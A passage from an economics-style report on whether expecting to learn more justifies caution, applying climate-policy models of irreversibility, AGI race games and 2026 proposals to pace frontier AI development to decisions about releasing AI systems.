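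In this example, perfect learning raises the immediate gain needed to justify early deployment from 0 to

6(1 − r)(w − q)

The figure is 6 in the original case, where there is no rival, the successor acts on the news and nobody can undo a release. If q exceeds w, the figure is negative and anticipated learning favours exposure. A rival makes the effect smaller but does not change its sign.

### Several countries and one pollutant

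When countries share a pollutant, one country's restraint lets the others emit more. In the earlier emissions model with a known severity of 2, suppose two countries each suffer the full damage and ignore the other's losses. If one emits a tonne less now, each will emit 0.4 tonnes more later, as long as both are still emitting. The final stock falls by only 0.2 tonnes, and half of the later increase in emissions goes to the country that did not cut its own.

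News can even leave such countries worse off. Suppose each country gains x − x²/2 from its own emissions x and loses z times total emissions, where z is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A country emits 1 − z if it knows its own z and 0.5 if it knows only the average.

If z is the same in both countries, learning it raises each country's average payoff from −0.125 to 0.01. If z is high in one country exactly when it is low in the other, learning it lowers the average payoff from −0.125 to −0.17. Total emissions in this second case are 1 whether or not the countries learn z, so the average damage does not change. But after learning z, one country emits 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the first country's extra tonnes are worth less than the tonnes the second gives up.

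These countries have a reason to make an agreement before the evidence arrives. If both promised to emit nothing, each would get 0, which is better than either average. Once they know the truth, the less affected country can get 0.28 by emitting as it likes, so it will refuse to sign. But neither country has a reason to cut emissions early on its own, because damage in this example is proportional to total emissions.

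Bramoulle and Treich find that uncertainty about damage can reduce countries' incentive to pollute when they do not cooperate, and can leave risk-averse polluters better off. They study the amount of uncertainty, not the prospect of learning more, so their result does not show whether anticipated learning justifies more or less caution. It is another reason not to assume that what helps a single planner also helps a group.

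### Races in which everyone bears the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two risk-neutral players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all human cognitive work. Let π be the probability that it is safe, V the prize, D each player's loss in a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes the whole prize, going first is worth

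πV − (1 − π)D − I

and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels. A player prefers going first whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose π = 0.5, V = 10, D = 20 and I = 1. Going first is worth −6 and going second −10, so each player races even though both expect a bad outcome. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from V = 2 to V = 22, and a larger D widens it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits can expect to survive, so a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

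The cancellation depends on comparing going first with going second, which leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If the rival will deploy only with probability r, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0, waiting is worth −10r, which is better than −6 when r is below 0.6. Tan in effect sets r to 1, but for any r below 1, a large enough catastrophe is a deterrent. At r = 0.9, for instance, waiting is better once D exceeds 80.

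This also explains most of the disagreement between Tan and a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint is stable in their model when the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the situation before a race, whereas in a race already under way each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. In the example, both views can be right, because each player should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or racing.

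Expecting to learn makes restraint slightly easier to sustain. Suppose that if both players wait, they learn whether AGI is safe, and each then has an even chance of winning a safe prize, with only the winner paying the cost. Waiting together is then worth 2.25 instead of 0, and the highest r at which a player should wait rises from 0.60 to 0.67. If r is 1, expecting to learn has no effect.

Tan's own model includes no such news. In it, the probability of safe AGI rises with the time spent on safety research, so delay makes AGI more likely to be safe without giving the players new information. Tan does argue that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) would not stop the race because the winner would still take everything. With the numbers above, neither player would prefer to go second unless a warning convinced them that the chance of safe AGI was below 10%.

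Concern about safety can make the race worse. A player who gives their own AGI a 0.6 probability of being safe, and the rival's 0.5, sees an extra benefit of 0.1 × 20 = 2 in going first. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so this player would race even if there were no prize for winning. The incentive grows with the player's fear of a catastrophe.

Tan proposes making the first player liable for damage, or sharing the prize. In the example, the liability would have to be 40, or the second player would have to receive about 48% of the prize. It is doubtful that liability would work for extinction, since no court would be left to enforce it. Tan replies that a developer cannot know in advance that a failure would be total, so the threat of liability for smaller disasters still deters unsafe deployment.

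### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. His argument is mainly about protection, but he also expects to learn more, since he describes current models as a rich source of insight into what can go wrong.

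Amodei's three steps address different ways waiting can fail. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, which could lower q. Coordination among companies in democratic countries would lower r among them, though he concedes that some forms face legal obstacles and need government support. Coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones, would lower r abroad.

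Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. President Trump refused the proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

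Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help a rival. In this report's terms, the objection is that r is high or that losing the lead is itself a large harm. The size of r depends partly on how long the pause lasts. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause shorter than that keeps r low whatever the rival intends, but it is worthwhile only if useful evidence or protection arrives in time.

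Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that it would. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research immediately to buy time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In his plan, an early pause could change r. A developer who takes r as fixed may never make the offer.

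Amodei returned to the subject in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals for legislation included letting the government block unsafe models and possibly making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build their successors. The power to block does more to make waiting valuable, because without it a company could spend 90 days learning that its model is dangerous and then use it anyway.

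Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic has thus promised to act on what it learns, but it judges its own progress, and the delay does not bind its rivals. Amodei himself argues that only a law can ensure that companies comply widely.

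A company's own conduct may also raise r. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic develops advanced AI partly to set an example of safe practice, but that doing so induces other companies to race as well. If so, a developer who goes ahead because they believe rivals will is helping to make that belief true.

An older scheme ties restraint directly to bad news. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. In the basic example, this targets the part of r that matters, since a rival's release of a safe system does no harm. But developers would have to agree to the scheme beforehand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports AI company employees who called for the ability to pace development, arguing that companies and governments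 may be unable to slow down when they need to if they have not prepared to cooperate by then.

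## Check how large the effect is: numerical models and experiments

The earlier checks give the direction of the effect. A developer choosing between a six-week pause and a one-year pause also needs to know its size. Size can mean how far anticipated learning shifts the best first choice, or how much the decision-maker loses by ignoring that shift.

In the emissions example without removal, a planner who will learn nothing emits 0.20 in the first period and gets a total payoff of 0.20. If the planner will learn the truth before the second period, emitting 0.20 in the first period gives a total payoff of 0.515, and emitting the best amount, 0.33, gives 0.542. Anticipated learning raises the best first-period emissions by two thirds, but a planner who ignored it when choosing those emissions would still get 92% of the benefit of learning.

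By contrast, if the release is permanent and the first-period gain is 10x − 5x², a developer who releases to everyone gets 6 with or without the information, because there are no customers left to decide about. A developer who releases to 40% and then waits for the information gets 7.8.

| | Best first choice, no learning | Best first choice, perfect learning | Gain from information if the first choice stays the same | Further gain from changing it |
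|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions, removal impossible | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.315 | 0.027 |
| Free withdrawal, no late additions | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Permanent release, free late additions | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |

In all three examples, the loss from a wrong first choice grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost very little.

### How climate economists run the comparison

Most of the numerical work concerns climate policy. Treich describes how a programmer adds learning to a climate model. The model has a separate emissions figure for each date and state of the world, and the programmer chooses the date on which the true state becomes known. A constraint keeps emissions the same in every state until that date, after which they can differ. Moving the date to the end of the run turns learning off without changing anything else in the model.

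In the small emissions model, the same constraint would force second-period emissions to be equal whether the severity is 0 or 8.

Treich adds that including information in a model greatly increases the computing needed, because the number of paths to search grows exponentially. With two possible messages each decade, for example, there are 1,024 paths after ten decades. A modeller can avoid this by assuming that all the uncertainty is resolved on a single date, but that leaves out weak and gradual news, the kind scientists usually produce.

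### Ulph and Ulph's version of Maddison's model

Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty about damage, learning and irreversibility to an empirical model of global warming that David Maddison had published in 1994. They found that learning lowers current abatement at most of the parameter settings they tried. The share of settings with this result is not the probability that the real climate has one of them.

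The result also depends on what the model's planner can do. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, point out that this planner owns no abatement equipment and cannot change the chance of a catastrophe. Equipment that the planner could not resell would be another reason to cut emissions less now. If the chance of catastrophe rose with the stock of greenhouse gas, that would be a reason to cut them more.

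Whether learning favours more or less abatement does not determine how large the cuts should be. If the best cut were 30% without learning and 25% with it, learning would favour less abatement, but the planner should still cut emissions by 25%. Times Higher Education nevertheless reported the research as showing that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, and that increasing them might even be beneficial. It quoted Alistair Ulph's view that "future preventative measures will be less expensive than we think now".

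### Why two early models found almost no effect

Gollier and colleagues report that learning had little or no effect on decisions in William Nordhaus's 1994 model and Alan Manne and Richard Richels's 1992 model, the best-known examples of such a small effect. Treich describes the same studies as finding only a modest advantage in controlling emissions immediately rather than waiting about ten years.

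The first finding compares a planner who will learn with one who won't, while the second compares two policies. Learning can make two policies almost equally good. In the original all-or-nothing release, for example, a developer with no test should deploy now, by a margin of 2. A 69% accurate test removes that margin, so deploying and waiting become equally good. Someone who compared deploying and waiting only with the test available would miss the test's effect.

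Gollier and colleagues' suggested explanation, logarithmic utility with no limit on removing past emissions, needs both parts. In their example of a toxic good, with logarithmic utility and no removal, learning leaves first-period consumption unchanged as long as the messages are weaker than about 57:43. Even after bad news, the planner wants to consume a little more, so the constraint against removal doesn't bind. Stronger messages make it bind and lower first-period consumption from 5.6 to 5.2 at 60:40 and to 4.3 at 70:30.

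A modeller could test the explanation by rerunning Nordhaus's model with a γ of ½ and then a γ of 2, to see whether the effects have opposite signs. Another run could return to logarithmic utility and add a constraint that binds after bad news. If learning still has no effect in any of these runs, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

The near-zero results don't justify modest cuts over the following decade either, though some people used them that way. If learning has no effect, the planner can ignore it when deciding how much to cut, but the right amount could still be large.

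### Sunk equipment against permanent gas

Nobody can act on new information in Narain and Fisher's theoretical model, discussed earlier, but their 1998 paper also contains a numerical model in which the planner can. The planner receives 10 units of output each period and divides them between consumption, which produces emissions, and equipment that reduces those emissions. A catastrophe may strike in any period and reveal how harmful the emitted gas is, after which the planner adjusts.

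Utility is quadratic in consumption and in the stock of gas, so no single γ describes it. At a consumption of 10, relative risk aversion is 0.25, but prudence is zero.

Narain and Fisher divide consumption when something is irreversible by consumption when it is reversible. This measures the effect of irreversibility, so the role of learning appears only when one sets the runs with learning beside the runs without it:

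- Making the equipment irreversible has no effect on consumption without learning. With learning, and a fixed chance of catastrophe, it changes consumption by less than 1%, mostly upwards. If the chance of catastrophe depends on the stock of gas, the effect disappears again.
- Making the gas more persistent lowers consumption by somewhere between 10% and 35% even without learning. It also lowers consumption with learning, and by more if the chance of catastrophe depends on the stock.

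The first result makes sense, because a planner who expects to learn nothing new has little use for the option of turning equipment back into consumption. The second shows that irreversibility can be a strong reason for caution on its own. If a modeller found a 20% fall in consumption and attributed it to anticipated learning, nearly all of the fall could actually be due to irreversibility.

The parameters limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. The planner can still turn up to half of the "irreversible" equipment back into consumption each period, and the "irreversible" gas decays by 30% a period, compared with 50% for the reversible kind. There is only a 0.002 probability that the catastrophe reveals high damage. Otherwise it reveals that the gas does no harm, so the news the planner is waiting for will almost certainly be good.

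Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, used a two-period model in which the planner may learn about damage. The effects go in the directions theory predicts. Sunk equipment lowers first-period investment in abatement, and a stock of gas that does not decay raises it. A risk of damage that depends on the stock also raises investment, regardless of how sunk the equipment is. Fisher and Narain found that sunk equipment had the strongest effect of the three, although in 1998 they had found that the persistence of the gas outweighed it.

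The same two economists got opposite rankings from two models of the same problem, perhaps partly because the models have different numbers of periods. With the 1998 decay rates and a 5% discount, slower decay adds about 1.08 units of later exposure for each unit emitted if every future period is counted, but only 0.19 in the next period, which is the only future period in a two-period model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because equipment also lasts for many periods.

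The size of the effect also depends on how a model defines irreversibility. Kolstad treated equipment as sunk if it wears out slowly. Narain and Fisher object that durable equipment may be easy to convert to another use, and they show that Kolstad's definition makes the effect of sunk equipment stronger. They also use a stricter definition for the stock of gas, which they count as irreversible only if people cannot remove it and it hardly decays. They cite an estimate that 13 to 18% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the air for several thousand years. A modeller of AI has to choose a definition too, because a secure computing facility may last ten years but be easy to sell after one.

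### Do people show the irreversibility effect?

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's result in the laboratory. Student subjects made two choices, the first framed as picking a portfolio and the second as an investment. The first choice determined how much flexibility they would have in the second. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information subjects could expect between the two choices, and found that subjects took less irreversible positions when they expected more.

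In a companion paper, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) avoided specific assumptions about how subjects decide. They suggest that the effect can occur even if people do not maximise expected utility. This is plausible, because the short proof for all-or-nothing choices requires only that better information never makes waiting less attractive. Many decision rules meet that condition, although the worst-case rule discussed earlier does not.

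The experiment tests the case in which theory favours caution, so subjects could also pass by habitually keeping their options open whenever they expected news. Giving them the payoffs of the emissions example, where someone who expects to learn should choose 0.33 instead of 0.20, would distinguish this habit from understanding. Subjects who understood the problem would raise their first choice, while those who followed the habit would lower it. In AI policy, the same habit would lead officials to the wrong decision when expecting to learn justifies less caution.

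The theory of real options, which applies the logic of option value to investments and purchases, implies that people should bid less for an item if they could easily buy it later, and more if they could easily return it. In *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?*, Corrigan (2004) found that bids depended on how hard participants thought it would be to delay or reverse a purchase outside the experiment, in a way that fits the theory. However, the study did not compare people who expected different amounts of information.

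In all these experiments, people decided what to do with their own money. A developer deciding how widely to release an AI system bears only part of any harm it causes, so even a strong irreversibility effect among students would not show that companies behave the same way.

### What carries over to AI

The climate results give modellers of AI development a method and a list of likely mistakes, but the effect sizes apply much less well to AI because the timing is so different.

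Suppose that the second-period payoffs of the original permanent release, 10 or −20, are spread evenly over the useful life of the system, and that the truth arrives after a fraction t of that life. Releasing now is still worth 3. Holding back until the truth arrives is worth 7(1 − t), because the developer loses the benefits of a safe system in the meantime. Compared with holding back for as long and learning nothing, learning raises the immediate gain needed to justify release by

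6(1 − t)

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for roughly 120 years, so a ten-year wait uses up about 8% of the relevant period (t = 0.08), and waiting is worth 6.4. An AI system may have a useful life of two years before a better one replaces it, so a one-year wait uses up half of that period, and waiting is worth only 3.5. If the evidence takes 15 months, waiting is worth 2.6 and the developer should release now. The value of waiting therefore depends on how long learning takes compared with the life of the system. A year of research would be very fast for climate policy but may be too slow for AI.

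Delay may also let a rival act first. If a rival will release a harmful system with probability r when the truth becomes known, waiting is worth (1 − t)(7 − 6r). Waiting is worth 3.5 if t is 0.5 and r is 0, and 4.6 if t is 0 and r is 0.4, so the developer should wait in both cases. But if t is 0.5 and r is 0.4, waiting is worth only 2.3, and the developer should release now. Modellers who check the two problems separately can therefore conclude that neither changes the decision.

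The chance that a constraint binds differs too. Gollier and colleagues think it rather unlikely that society will ever want to emit a negative amount of greenhouse gas. For a developer who has published a model's weights, the equivalent constraint binds after any test result that makes the developer wish fewer copies existed. In the permanent release, the size of the effect equals the probability of such a result times the average loss per unit that follows it. With the 80% accurate test, this is 0.38 × 8.9 = 3.4.

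An unlikely harm can matter as much as a likelier one. If there is a 1% chance of losing 600 per unit, perfect information reduces the marginal value of early exposure by 0.01 × 600 = 6, the same as with a 30% chance of losing 20 per unit. A modeller who drops unlikely outcomes to save computing time may miss the whole effect.

### What a model of AI should report

Gans's two-period model compares adoption with and without learning at a single prior. In the earlier example, a planner who could not learn by doing should adopt only if the probability of harm was at most 25%. Learning by doing raised that limit to 40%. The payoffs were chosen for convenience, so the gap of 15 percentage points is not an estimate for real AI systems.

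Acemoglu and Lensman, Gan and Jones do not make this comparison. Isolating learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would require a signal whose accuracy could change without affecting how soon a disaster arrives.

A useful report would give enough detail for a reader to repeat both runs. For the permanent release with an 80% accurate test, it would look like this:

| What to report | Value in the example |
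|---|---|
| Prior and payoffs | 0.3 probability of harm; 10 or −20 per unit later; 10x − 5x² now |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral |
| What arrives, and when | A test that is right 80% of the time, before the second choice, whatever the exposure |
| Possible later moves | Free additions, no withdrawal |
| Best first-period exposure | 1 without the test, 0.66 with it |
| Chance that the constraint binds | 38% |
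| Loss from ignoring the test in the first period | 0.58 |
| Best exposure with the test if a late start costs 2 per unit | 0.78 |

A developer can use the loss from ignoring the test to judge whether the calculation is worth doing. In the last row, a modest penalty for starting late removes about a third of the effect, which shows how much the answer depends on one doubtful assumption.

If protection as well as information arrives over time, the two runs should include the same protection. If γ is not zero, the modeller should also vary risk aversion separately from willingness to shift consumption.

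Both runs must use the same prior, and the comparison should be repeated at other priors because the direction of the effect can change. In the earlier example with costly withdrawal, learning favoured caution at a prior of 0.3 and exposure at a prior of 0.6. Two research groups could each correctly publish one of these results and appear to disagree about learning when they disagree only about how dangerous the system is.
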